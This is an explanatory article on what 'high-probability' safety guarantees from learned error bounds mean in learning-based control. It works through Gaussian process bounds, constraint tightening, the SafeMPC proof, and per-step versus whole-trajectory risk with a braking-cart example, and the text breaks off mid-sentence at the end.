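# What probabilistic safety guarantees from learned error bounds assert

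## Learned error bounds and the parts of a safety guarantee

A controller turns measurements of a machine into commands, such as how hard to brake or how far to open a valve. Many controllers choose their commands by using a model to predict what the machine will do next. In learning-based control, engineers derive part of the model from physics and fit the rest to data. The fitted part is never exactly right, and the designer has to plan for its error where a mistake could break hardware or hurt someone. Papers in the field usually do this with a theorem that the machine stays within its limits "with high probability", often 95% or 99%.

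Such theorems rely on a learned error bound, which is a data-derived limit on the gap between the learned model and the true system. If the bound is wrong, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* that their safety constraints are as reliable as their statistical model.

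The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety guarantees into three levels. At the strongest level, the constraints always hold. At the middle level, a constraint holds with a stated probability. At the weakest, the design only encourages the machine to respect the constraints, for instance by penalizing violations. Guarantees from learned error bounds mostly belong to the middle level.

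### A system with a known and an unknown part

The usual starting point is a machine whose next state is the sum of two functions:

$$x(t+1) = h(x(t),u(t)) + g(x(t),u(t))$$

Here x is the state (such as a position, speed or temperature), u is the command, h is the model the engineer already has, and g is whatever h leaves out. Koller and colleagues used this form in 2019, and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. In the safety theorems of both papers, g is a fixed function that the engineer doesn't know but that stays the same from run to run.

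For example, a cart runs on a straight track with a wall 1.00 m from the start. The state is the cart's position. Each command makes the cart roll some distance and brake to a halt, and the safety constraint is that it must stop before the wall. The physics model gives h, the predicted stopping point, and g covers the effects of worn brake pads, a slight slope in the track and a sticky wheel.

To learn g, the engineer runs the cart, measures where it stops and subtracts the prediction. Each difference, or residual, equals g at that position and command plus measurement noise.

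### Gaussian process regression

The standard tool for turning residuals into a model of g is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the values of the function at those inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Write z for an input, meaning a state and a command together. A kernel k(z, z′) specifies how strongly the values at z and z′ vary together, and the most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, here for a single input dimension:

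$$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The amplitude s sets how large g is likely to be. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the values of g at them are nearly unrelated. Engineers typically choose both by maximising the likelihood of the data, then hold them fixed while computing error bounds, as in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026). Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that this optimisation has local optima and that its result depends on the starting point.

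Before any data, the GP has mean zero and standard deviation s everywhere. After n residuals, collected in a vector y, the updated distribution has the mean and variance

$$\mu(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z)$$

where K_n holds the kernel values between pairs of data points, k_n(z) holds those between the data points and z, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the standard deviation assumed for the noise. The mean μ is the best guess at g. The standard deviation σ measures how uncertain that guess still is.

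Suppose s is 10 cm and λ is 5 cm, and the engineer runs the cart six times from the same position with the same command. On average it stops 5 cm past the prediction. The formulas then give μ = 4.8 cm, slightly below the average because the GP's prior mean is zero, and σ = 2 cm. For a command one length scale away, where the engineer has made no runs, they give μ = 2.9 cm and σ = 8.0 cm. Three length scales away, the six runs have almost no effect, and σ is about 10 cm.

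The measured values y appear in μ but not in σ. If the six stopping points had been scattered over half a metre, σ would still be 2 cm unless the engineer had refitted s, ℓ and λ. A small σ therefore shows that there are data nearby, but not that the model fits them.

### The kernel's function space and the error bound

GP regression treats g as a random draw. Many safety theorems treat it as fixed, and they then need some other way to exclude functions so wild that no finite data set could pin them down. The kernel provides one. Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. A function f with weights α₁, α₂, … on bumps at z₁, z₂, … has a squared norm of

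$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(z_i,z_j)$$

Koller and colleagues describe this RKHS norm as a measure of a function's complexity. With the cart's amplitude of 10 cm, a single bump 10 cm high has norm 1, and a bump 30 cm high has norm 3. Abrupt changes also raise the norm. Any function in the space that swings from +10 cm to −10 cm within half a length scale has a norm of at least 4.1. Many error bounds need a known upper limit on the norm of g, which nobody can determine by inspecting a brake pad.

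The norm also gives σ a meaning that involves no randomness. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, when the data are free of noise, σ(z) is the largest possible error of μ at z if the unknown function has norm 1. A function with norm at most B is therefore certain to stay within B·σ(z) of μ(z) everywhere. With noisy data this is no longer certain, because an unlucky set of measurements can move μ far from the true function. A useful bound has to exclude the unluckiest sets, and the failure probability δ is the probability allowed for them.

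The random draw and the norm limit are different assumptions, even though both lead to the same μ and σ. For the usual kernels, whose function spaces are infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the GP lies outside the kernel's own RKHS with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues add that under suitable conditions it lies in a slightly larger RKHS. The two assumptions are therefore closely related, but a theorem proved under one does not automatically hold under the other.

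The learned error bound itself nearly always looks like this:

$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

In words, the true function never differs from the learned one by more than β times the model's standard deviation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that all common bounds have this form. For a fixed g, the scaling factor β depends on the norm limit, the noise level and δ, through a formula that differs between theorems.

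The words "for all z" matter because a planner searches many possible commands for one that looks good, and nobody can tell beforehand which one it will choose. A bound that holds with 95% probability at one input chosen in advance would not cover the input the planner ends up choosing. Jagdt and colleagues therefore require a bound that holds over the whole range of states and commands at once. Koller and colleagues have a slightly weaker requirement, that the bound hold jointly at a finite number of inputs in each time step.

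### Tightening the constraint

In the track example, let σ be 2 cm at the planned command and let β be 2, so the error bound is 4 cm. The planner predicts that the cart will stop at h + μ, but the true stopping point is h + g. The planner therefore accepts a command only if h + μ is at most 0.96 m, which is stricter than the real limit. This is called constraint tightening. If the error bound holds, the cart stops no further than 0.96 + 0.04 = 1.00 m. That conclusion follows by arithmetic, so the probability in the safety guarantee comes entirely from the error bound.

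A more cautious bound leaves the planner less room. At the command one length scale away, where σ is 8 cm, the same β of 2 takes 16 cm off the track and leaves the planner 0.84 m. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that performance usually degrades as the set of possible models grows, and that a large enough set can make the task impossible. Designers therefore always have a reason to want a small β.

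Published controllers use more elaborate versions of the same method. In a test problem in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the constraint is a lower limit, so the error bound is subtracted from the prediction rather than added. The known part plus μ minus the bound must not fall below the limit, with δ set to 0.001. When a plan covers several steps, uncertainty about where the cart is now adds to uncertainty about where it goes next. To account for this, Koller and colleagues compute an ellipsoid for each step that contains every state the system could have reached. Each ellipsoid has to fit inside the limits, and the last one has to fit inside a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe. In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) plan in continuous time and surround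 the predicted path with a tube whose width follows an equation driven by βσ along the path. The tube's width at each moment determines how much the constraints are tightened.

The designer can also pick the tightening first and then work out how much model error it tolerates, as in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). A 4 cm margin on the cart tolerates a 4 cm error. If the model's error is larger, the planner may find no acceptable plan even at the start, and the designer has to change the margin or improve the model.

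### What can be random

A probability needs something that varies. In this field at least five things can, and papers choose differently among them.

The probability most often concerns measurement noise. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability in their bound is over the noise in the data, while the unknown function is "just some deterministic function". If the engineer repeated the cart's six trial runs many times, each repetition would give six slightly different numbers and a new μ. The bound would hold in some repetitions and fail in others. In the runs that actually took place, the bound either held or failed, but nobody knows which.

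The unknown function can itself be random, but only if someone assumes a prior, a probability distribution for the function before any data. The cart's brakes are then one draw from a population of possible brakes. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) models the unknown function this way, uses a computer to draw further functions from the same distribution, and builds its bounds from the highest and lowest of those draws. The computer's draws are also random, which adds a second layer of probability. Scampicchio and colleagues also write their general error bound with the probability taken over the GP after its update with data.

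A guarantee's probability can also cover disturbances during operation, such as a draught or a bump in the track. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) defines its probabilities over such disturbances, given the current state and command. Dubied and colleagues instead assume only that disturbances stay within a known bounded set, and plan for the worst of them, so disturbances contribute nothing to the failure probability.

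The initial state may also vary. Brunke and colleagues draw it at random from some distribution, whereas Koller and colleagues allow any state inside a known safe region. On the track, the first case is a cart that someone puts down roughly at the zero mark, and the second is a cart that may start anywhere in the first ten centimetres.

The last source is a calibration sample, data that the engineer holds back from training and uses to set or check the error bound. If the engineer holds back fifty runs of the cart and sets the margin so that it would have covered nearly all of them, the margin depends on which fifty runs those were. Guarantees that rely on calibration have the same dependence. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit that its guarantee is not an unconditional hard constraint, because it depends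 on how well the learned predictors are calibrated.

### Four questions

Given all this, a reader can take any "high probability" guarantee apart by asking four things of it.

1. Which event does the probability belong to? It might be that the cart stays clear of the wall, or only that the error bound holds.
2. Over what time? The event might concern one step, each step separately, a run of fixed length, or all future time.
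3. What is the probability over? The candidates are the sources of randomness above, alone or in combination.
4. Under which assumptions? These are conditions such as the norm limit, and the stated probability makes no allowance for their being false.

The fourth question tends to get the least attention, perhaps because the answer appears pages away from the theorem. Yet Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. The answers differ a good deal, even among papers that all state high-probability guarantees.

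| Work | Event | Time | Probability over | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and colleagues | State and command within limits | All steps together, without end | Noise in the data | Known norm limit; noise with light tails; a safe backup controller |
| Dubied and colleagues | State and command within limits | All future time together | Noise in the data | Known norm limit; known range for the slope of g; bounded disturbances |
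| *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* | State within the safe set | Each step up to a fixed horizon, separately | Disturbances | Independent disturbances from one distribution |
| Tokmak and colleagues | Unknown functions within their bounds | Each round of learning, separately | The unknown function, and the computer's draws | Unknown function and draws share one distribution |

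### One sentence, several meanings

Suppose the engineer's report contains the sentence "the cart is safe with probability 95%". Here are some things that sentence could mean.

- At each step, taken by itself, the chance that the cart crosses the line is at most 5%.
- Over a whole run, the chance that it crosses the line even once is at most 5%.
- If the engineer repeated the six trial runs many times and rebuilt the controller each time, at least 95% of the resulting controllers would never let the cart cross.
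- Given the prior and the six measurements, there is a 95% probability that the brakes are such that the cart stays clear.
- With this cart and this controller, at least 95 runs in 100 stay clear on average, and a draught spoils the others.
- At the planned command, the model's own normal distribution puts about 95% of its weight within two standard deviations of μ.

The last of these concerns the model's error at one input and does not mention the wall. It is also the quickest way to get 95% from β = 2, so there is reason to suspect it whenever a paper uses that value without saying where it came from. The first two can look nearly identical because, in symbols, they differ only in whether "for all t" is outside or inside the probability.

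What the 5% refers to matters to anyone operating the carts. Suppose a warehouse runs 100 identical carts on software built from the same six trial runs. If the 5% refers to draughts, the operator should expect up to five bad runs in every hundred, spread across the fleet. If it refers to noise in the six trial runs, the error bound either holds for all 100 carts or fails for all of them, and more driving does not change which.

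## How a bound on model error becomes a claim about constraints

For a single stop before a wall, it is enough to subtract the error bound from the length of the track. A machine that runs all day makes thousands of moves, each starting wherever the last one ended, and its engineer wants a statement about all of them. Koller and colleagues prove one for their controller SafeMPC. MPC, or model predictive control, means planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first command and then planning again. They define a system as δ-safe if

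$$\Pr\left[\text{for all } t:\ x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } u_t \in \mathcal{U}\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where 𝒳 contains the permitted states and 𝒰 the permitted commands. Their main theorem is that SafeMPC is δ-safe if it starts inside a known safe region. Because "for all t" stands inside the probability, this is a whole-trajectory guarantee with no end date.

The proof starts from an event E that has probability at least 1 − δ. In E, the model's error stays within βσ at every input, in every component of the state, and for every model the controller will ever have, from the first data point onwards. The assumption that Koller and colleagues state covers only finitely many inputs per step, but their proof invokes a lemma that covers all inputs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on a lemma that covers all updates, inputs and state components together.

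### Enclosing the states a plan can reach

The next step turns the bound into sets of possible states. Suppose the state lies somewhere in an ellipsoid and the planner considers a command. Koller and colleagues replace the true dynamics f = h + g with a simpler function f̃, which follows a straight-line approximation of h and holds the learned part constant at its value μ in the centre of the ellipsoid. For a state at distance r from the centre, the error of this shortcut in each component is at most

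$$|f - \tilde f| \;\le\; \beta\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla h}\,r^2 + L_g\, r$$

The first term is the learned error bound at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the physics model, and the third covers how much g can change between the centre and the actual state. The designer has to know L_g, a limit on the slope of g, although Koller and colleagues also give a version that uses only slopes of known functions. They enlarge the predicted ellipsoid by the total error from these three terms, enclose the result in a new ellipsoid and repeat for the next command.

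In the cart example, the sets grow quickly. Suppose the cart's physics model is "position plus commanded distance", which has no curvature, and g changes by at most 0.2 cm for every centimetre the starting point shifts. With β = 2 and σ = 2 cm at each planned move, the first stop is uncertain by 4 cm. The second is uncertain by 8.8 cm, made up of 4 cm carried over from the first, 4 cm from the new error bound and 0.8 cm from the change in g. The third is uncertain by 14.6 cm, so the planner must aim it no further than about 0.85 m.

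To slow this growth, Koller and colleagues plan with correction rules as well as fixed commands. If the cart overshoots its first predicted stop by 3 cm, the rule shortens the second move. Scampicchio and colleagues still judge the method overly conservative, because it rounds up to an ellipsoid at every step and uses slope limits that apply everywhere. But the rounding can only make the sets too large, so whenever E holds, the true states lie inside them for the whole plan.

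### A plan that always has an ending

A plan covers only a few steps, and a machine can be within its limits at the last step but still be heading for a crash. The proof therefore needs a backup controller and a safe region. From any state in the safe region, the backup must keep the true machine within its limits forever, using only permitted commands. The machine may leave the safe region, provided it never leaves 𝒳. For the cart this is trivial, because once stopped it can stay where it is. For a car, Koller and colleagues suggest a simple controller that steadies it near the centre of its lane.

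At every time step, SafeMPC searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the ellipsoids inside 𝒳 and brings the last one into the safe region. Every command that the correction rules could produce must also lie in 𝒰. If the search succeeds, the controller applies the first command. If it fails, the controller continues with the rest of its last successful plan, followed by the backup controller.

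The search can fail even when the error bound is correct. After one step, a new plan of the same length has to extend one step further than the old one, and there may be no extra command that brings the final ellipsoid back into the safe region. Control theorists call the guarantee that a solution always exists recursive feasibility. Koller and colleagues do not prove it for their planner, which continues with the old plan when the search fails.

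The rest of the proof uses induction to show that if E holds, then at every time step the controller has a sequence of commands that keeps the machine within its limits until it reaches the safe region, where the backup can take over.

1. At the start, the machine is in the safe region and the controller holds the backup, so the claim is true.
2. Suppose the claim is true at some step. The controller carries out the first command, and the machine stays within its limits. If the planner then finds a new plan, the ellipsoids of that plan contain the true states and end in the safe region. If it finds none, the rest of the old plan followed by the backup does the job. Either way, the claim is true at the next step.

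The old plan may be based on a model the controller has since updated. This is not a problem, because E covers every model, past and future.

### One random event

Koller and colleagues word their induction as if each successive controller were itself "δ-safe", which could give the impression that a new 5% risk enters at every step. The argument is sound because E comes first. Once E is given, nothing in the two steps above is random. If S is the event that the machine stays within its limits at all times, the whole proof amounts to

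$$E \subseteq S, \quad\text{so}\quad \Pr[S] \ge \Pr[E] \ge 1-\delta$$

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, apply the same reasoning to stability and performance instead of constraints. They build a set that contains the unknown part of the system with probability at least 1 − δ, then design a controller that works for everything in the set, so the controller works on the true system with at least that probability. When a system has several learned parts, they give each an equal share of δ and apply a union bound. Results that all follow from one joint bound need no such division, which is why every intermediate claim in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) has the same probability of 1 − δ.

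This is also why δ need not grow with running time. In a deterministic system, the current state and command settle the next state completely, and the only randomness is the noise in the measurements used for learning. New noisy measurements do keep arriving, but E already includes all of them. The price shows up in β instead. Koller and colleagues use

$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

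where B is the norm limit, λ the noise level and γ_n the most that n measurements could reveal about g. Since γ_n rises with n, β rises too. A longer run leaves the 95% intact but tends to call for a larger multiple of σ.

### When the backup or the exact measurement is missing

Without the backup controller, E may still hold and the ellipsoids may still be correct, but the induction stops when the planner first finds no solution and the old plan runs out, so the guarantee covers only the length of one plan. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) first uses a set of sampled functions to obtain a guarantee of 1 − δ over a finite horizon. To extend this guarantee to a controller that keeps replanning, the method must preserve recursive feasibility, which it does by discarding samples over time while ensuring that one close to the true dynamics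 remains.

Koller and colleagues assume that the backup works on the true machine, and δ doesn't include the probability that it fails. In their simulations they could derive the backup from the true dynamics, which an engineer with a real machine doesn't know. A backup designed from a faulty physics model may fail in exactly the situations where it is needed.

The proof also assumes that the planner knows the current state exactly, even though the model learns from noisy observations. If a sensor places the cart 3 cm too far back, the first set does not contain the true position, and later sets may not either, however good the learned model is. Koller and colleagues describe two ways to handle measurement error. If the error has a known limit, the planner can start from a set instead of a point. For the cart, a limit of 1 cm would raise the uncertainty of the first stop from 4 cm to 5.2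 cm: 1 cm for the start, 4 cm for the error bound and 0.2 cm for the change in g. If the error has no fixed limit, the designer needs another probabilistic bound on the state that holds jointly at all time steps, and its failure probability is added to δ.

### Outside the event

If E fails, the theorem does not limit how often the machine breaks its constraints, or by how much. The cart might stop a millimetre past the line once, or hit the wall at full speed on every run.

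Failures can repeat because the unknown function is fixed. Suppose the six trial runs were unlucky, so the model predicts a stop at 0.96 m when the cart actually stops at 1.03 m. If the engineer then freezes the model, the cart hits the wall every time the planner chooses that command. A controller that keeps learning may correct the mistake, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, let alone before the first collision.

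Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, report an example of a false bound on a real machine. They flew a small quadrotor up and down near the floor, with a safety controller that allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s², which was more than enough in still air. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the ground, whose effect grew stronger as the quadrotor descended. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again when its planned path next took it into the same region. The failure came from a change in the surroundings rather than unlucky noise, so δ never covered it. In either case, a safety controller that relies on a false bound is wrong each time the machine returns to the place where the bound is false.

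Fisac and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the quadrotor compared new measurements with the bound during flight, and the safety controller took over when confidence in the bound fell too low. With this check, the quadrotor avoided the air near the fan for the rest of the flight. In another test, a GP model learned from only ten seconds of flight produced a safe region that was too large. The check intervened several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a model learned from twenty seconds of data replaced the first. The check guarantees safety only locally, so it limits the damage from a false bound but does not restore the original theorem's guarantee.

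The two readings of 5% that mattered for the warehouse fleet also differ for a single cart that makes 100 runs. If each run independently has a 5% chance of ending in the wall, the cart will hit it five times on average, and the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.6%. Suppose instead that the error bound has a 5% chance of being false, and that the cart collides on every run if the bound is false and on none if it is true. The average is still five collisions, but the chance of 100 clean runs is 95%, and the chance of 100 collisions is 5%.

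The operator should also react differently to a first collision in the two cases. With independent failures, one collision is roughly what the operator should have expected. With a single event, no collision can happen while E and the other assumptions hold, so one collision proves that at least one of them is false. The operator should then stop the cart, because the 95% no longer applies to its next run.

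### Why the failure rate can be far below δ

The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability of safety, and the true value can be much higher. One reason is that a machine can be safe without the bound. Splitting the probability into two cases gives

$$\Pr[S] = 1\cdot\Pr[E] + \Pr[S \mid \text{not } E]\,\Pr[\text{not } E]$$

and the second term cannot be negative. Fisac and colleagues use this step for a local safety condition and point out that the term will usually be positive, because many errors outside the bound do not push the machine towards danger. A cart that stops 10 cm short of its prediction has violated a 4 cm error bound and is nowhere near the wall.

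The bound may also hold more often than its target probability requires. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a simulated system drawn from the GP prior, so that the model's assumptions were true by construction. For a target of 50%, an analytic formula gave a β of 5.48, and the bound held with a probability of 99.7%. A β estimated from random draws was 4.26 and met the target almost exactly. The larger β made the computed safe set more conservative, so it recovered 69.8% of the truly safe states, compared with 78.8% for the smaller β.

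The violation rate can be far below δ, so an operator who reads δ = 5% as "one controller in twenty will crash" may overestimate the danger many times over. A record without violations also doesn't show that the designer calculated δ correctly, because if the bound is loose enough, there may be no violations even when its assumptions are quite wrong.

### A second failure budget for disturbances

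The machine has been deterministic so far, but suppose a random draught pushes the cart on every run. If the draught has a known maximum, the sets only get larger. But if it is normally distributed, no finite margin covers every gust, so the designer has to accept a second way of failing.

In *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) divide the gap between the predicted and the real state into a part caused by model error and a part caused by noise. One set contains the model-error part at all times with probability p_θ, and another contains the noise part at any given step with probability p_s. If the model's uncertainty and the noise are independent, the sum of the two sets contains the whole gap at that step with probability at least p_θ·p_s.

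A designer can also skip the independence assumption and add the failure probabilities, using the union bound:

$$\Pr[\text{within limits at step } t] \ge 1 - \delta_{\text{model}} - \delta_{\text{noise}}$$

If two failure probabilities are 1% each, multiplying the success probabilities gives 98.01%, and subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 100% gives 98%, so the simpler rule of adding lowers the guarantee by only 0.01 percentage points. Adding is also safer for a controller that learns while it runs. The same gust pushes the machine and enters the data for the next model, so the two failures may not be independent, as multiplication requires.

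The designer can choose how to divide the total failure probability. Suppose the cart's 4 cm error bound has a failure probability of 1%, and the draught has a standard deviation of 1 cm. To keep the total at 5% for a given stop, the designer can allow 4% for the draught, which requires a margin of 1.75 cm. The planner then has to aim 5.75 cm short of the wall. In a car simulation, Wabersich and colleagues set the combined level at 98%, and their margins reduced the permitted distance from the road's centre from 1 m to 0.87 m.

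Unbounded noise can also make replanning fail, because one strong gust can leave the machine in a state from which no plan exists. SafeMPC can safely start each new plan from the measured state because nothing inside E is random. Wabersich and colleagues instead plan from a simulated, noise-free state and use feedback to pull the real machine towards it. If a solution exists at the start, one then exists at every later step, regardless of the noise.

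The 1% budget for model error counts only once, because the same error bound applies at every stop. Each stop brings a new draught, so the 4% budget for the draught counts again each time. Over ten stops, the failure probability is therefore at most 1% + 10 × 4% = 41%, by the union bound.

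## Each step or the whole trajectory

The 41% for ten stops came from adding up the failure probabilities of single stops. Some papers that give a guarantee for single steps don't do this addition, and a reader can easily mistake 95% per step for 95% per run. To isolate the difference, suppose for now that the engineer knows the cart's model exactly, so that only draughts can push the cart over the line.

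### Where "for all t" stands

For a run of T steps, a controller has a per-step guarantee if

$$\text{for all } t \le T:\quad \Pr[x_t \in \mathcal{X}] \ge 1-\delta$$

and a whole-trajectory guarantee if

$$\Pr[\text{for all } t \le T:\ x_t \in \mathcal{X}] \ge 1-\delta$$

The two lines differ only in the order of their symbols. The whole-trajectory guarantee implies the per-step one, because a run that stays within its limits throughout also stays within them at each step, but the reverse does not hold. With δ = 5% and 50 steps, the same per-step guarantee is compatible with very different chances of at least one violation during a run. If each step has a 5% chance of violation, independent of the others, the chance of no violations is 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%, so the chance of at least one is 92.3%. If violations always occur together, so that a run violates its limits at every step or at none, the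 chance of at least one is 5%. If 5% of runs fail only at step 1, another 5% only at step 2 and so on, every run has failed by step 20, and the chance is 100%.

The name of a guarantee is not a reliable guide to whether it covers each step or the whole trajectory, so it is safer to check the formula. For a vehicle with several constraints, *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes individual limits (one constraint at one time), stage-wise limits (any constraint at one time) and mission-wide limits (any constraint at any time). Of these, only a mission-wide limit covers the whole trajectory. But "joint" can mean jointly over time or jointly over several constraints at one moment, and *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* uses "finite-horizon probabilistic safety" for a formula with "for all t" outside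 the probability, which applies to each step separately.

### Dividing a budget with the union bound

The usual way from single steps to a whole run is the union bound. If the probability of a violation at step t is at most δ_t, then

$$\Pr[\text{a violation at some } t \le T] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

whether or not the violations are related. With 5% per step over 50 steps the sum is 2.5, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is worthless. With 0.1% per step, the sum is 5%.

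For the cart, the smaller budget means a wider margin. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) explain in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that the exact margin for a linear system with normally distributed noise is the standard deviation times a quantile of the standard normal distribution. If draughts shift the stopping point by a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a 5% limit per step requires a margin of 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 cm, and a 0.1% limit requires 3.09 × 2 = 6.2 cm. The whole-trajectory guarantee therefore takes up another 2.9 cm of track. The margin grows slowly with the length of the run, to 7.4 cm for 500 steps and 8.5 cm for 5,000.

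These figures depend heavily on the tail of the normal distribution, and more so as the budget per step shrinks. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a valid margin for any distribution, though Barbosa and Löfberg warn that it is very conservative when the noise is in fact normal. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023) uses the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which needs a distribution with a single peak. For the same 2 cm, the margins are:

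| Assumption about the draught | 5% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3.3 cm | 6.2 cm |
| Any distribution with a single peak | 5.6 cm | 42 cm |
| Any distribution | 8.7 cm | 63 cm |

An engineer who has checked the normal distribution against a few hundred samples has hardly any evidence about the one-in-a-thousand events that now matter.

### How loose the sum is

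*Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* also states that the union bound is exact only when the constraints are independent. This is a slip, since the bound is exact when no two violations can happen in the same run. If two independent events each have a 50% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 75%, but the bound gives 100%. For fifty independent steps at 0.1% each, though, the combined risk is 4.9% and the bound gives 5%, and using the exact formula instead of the sum would save the cart less than a fifth of a millimetre.

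The bound becomes loose when several violations occur in the same run. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) simulated an autonomous truck that reaches an unregulated crossing at the same time as a truck with a human driver, who brakes or keeps going at random. The planner computed a seven-step strategy once, which was then tested in 10,000 simulations. A step counted as a violation if the trucks came within 0.6 m of each other. With a 5% limit on the risk at each step, 4.94% of runs contained a violation, and the average number of violating steps across all runs was 0.162. Runs with a violation therefore had about 3.3 violating steps on average, so adding up the risks of the steps would have overstated the risk of the whole run by the same factor. With a 5% limit on the sum, only 1.72% of runs contained a violation, about a third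 of what the limit allowed. The extra caution also made the truck's trip about 11% worse on the planner's own measure.

The per-step planner also kept the risk for the whole run below 5%, but only because its violations clustered in the same runs. Its constraints allowed a 5% risk at each of the seven steps, which could have added up to 35% over the whole run.

### Uneven shares

The union bound doesn't require every move to have an equal share of the 5%. Suppose that 40 of the cart's 50 moves end at least 12 cm from the wall. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, each of those moves has about a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing the line, so the other ten can share almost all of the 5%. At 0.5% each, they need a margin of 5.2 cm instead of 6.2 cm. If only one move goes near the wall, it can have the entire 5%, and its margin falls back to 3.3 cm.

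*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces this idea, known as risk allocation, to work by Ono and Williams in 2008 and compares it to dividing up a scarce resource. The best division and the plan depend on each other, so *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) alternates between the two. It starts with some division, finds the best controller for it and computes the true risk at every constraint. Where the true risk is below its allotment, it moves some of the allotment to constraints that have used theirs up. Then it solves the problem again. Allowing more risk never raises the minimum of the objective, so the objective cannot rise from one round to the next.

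While the controller runs, Barbosa and Löfberg optimise both the division and the feedback rule that corrects for disturbances. Optimising both freely is intractable, so their controller picks the rule from a list that the designer computes beforehand. Even an optimal division leaves some slack. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), on power grids, observes that neither equal nor optimal shares account for the probability that several constraints fail together.

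### One tube for the whole run

A designer can also bound the entire path at once. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, compare the real path X_t with a nominal path x_t, which starts at the same place and receives the same commands but has no noise. They then use a radius r_t for which

$$\Pr\left[\|X_t - x_t\| \le r_t \ \text{ for all } t \le T\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

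The planner keeps the nominal path at least r_t inside the limits at every step, so whenever the event in brackets occurs, the real path stays within the limits for the whole run. In the SafeMPC proof, too, a single random event implies safety at every step.

The radius depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges a gap between the two paths. Suppose a built-in position controller halves any gap on each move, and the displacements caused by draughts have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. For δ = 5%, the formula Liu and colleagues use gives a radius of at most 10.1 cm for 50 moves and 12.4 cm for 5,000. If nothing shrinks the gap, the displacements accumulate, and the formula gives 43 cm for 50 moves and 4.3 m for 5,000.

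Replanning doesn't widen this tube. The planner may look at the real state and change its mind, but the new command goes to both paths. For a linear system with the matrix A, the command then cancels out of the gap:

$$X_{t+1} - x_{t+1} = A(X_t - x_t) + w_t$$

where w_t is the noise. Liu and colleagues show that in nonlinear systems, too, the bound on the gap requires only the properties of the system without the planner.

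They tested the method on a simulated unicycle for 30 steps and a simulated quadrotor for 2,000 steps. In both cases, the proof gives a 99.9% guarantee for the whole run. All 1,000 sampled runs of each system were safe. This is encouraging but can't confirm the 99.9% figure, since a controller that failed in 0.2% of runs would still have a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

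### Replanning with a fresh budget

Most controllers that replan have no such tube. At every step they measure the current state and look for a plan that meets a probabilistic constraint from there. Suppose the cart's planner requires, at each move, a chance of at least 95% that the next stop is within the limits. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives

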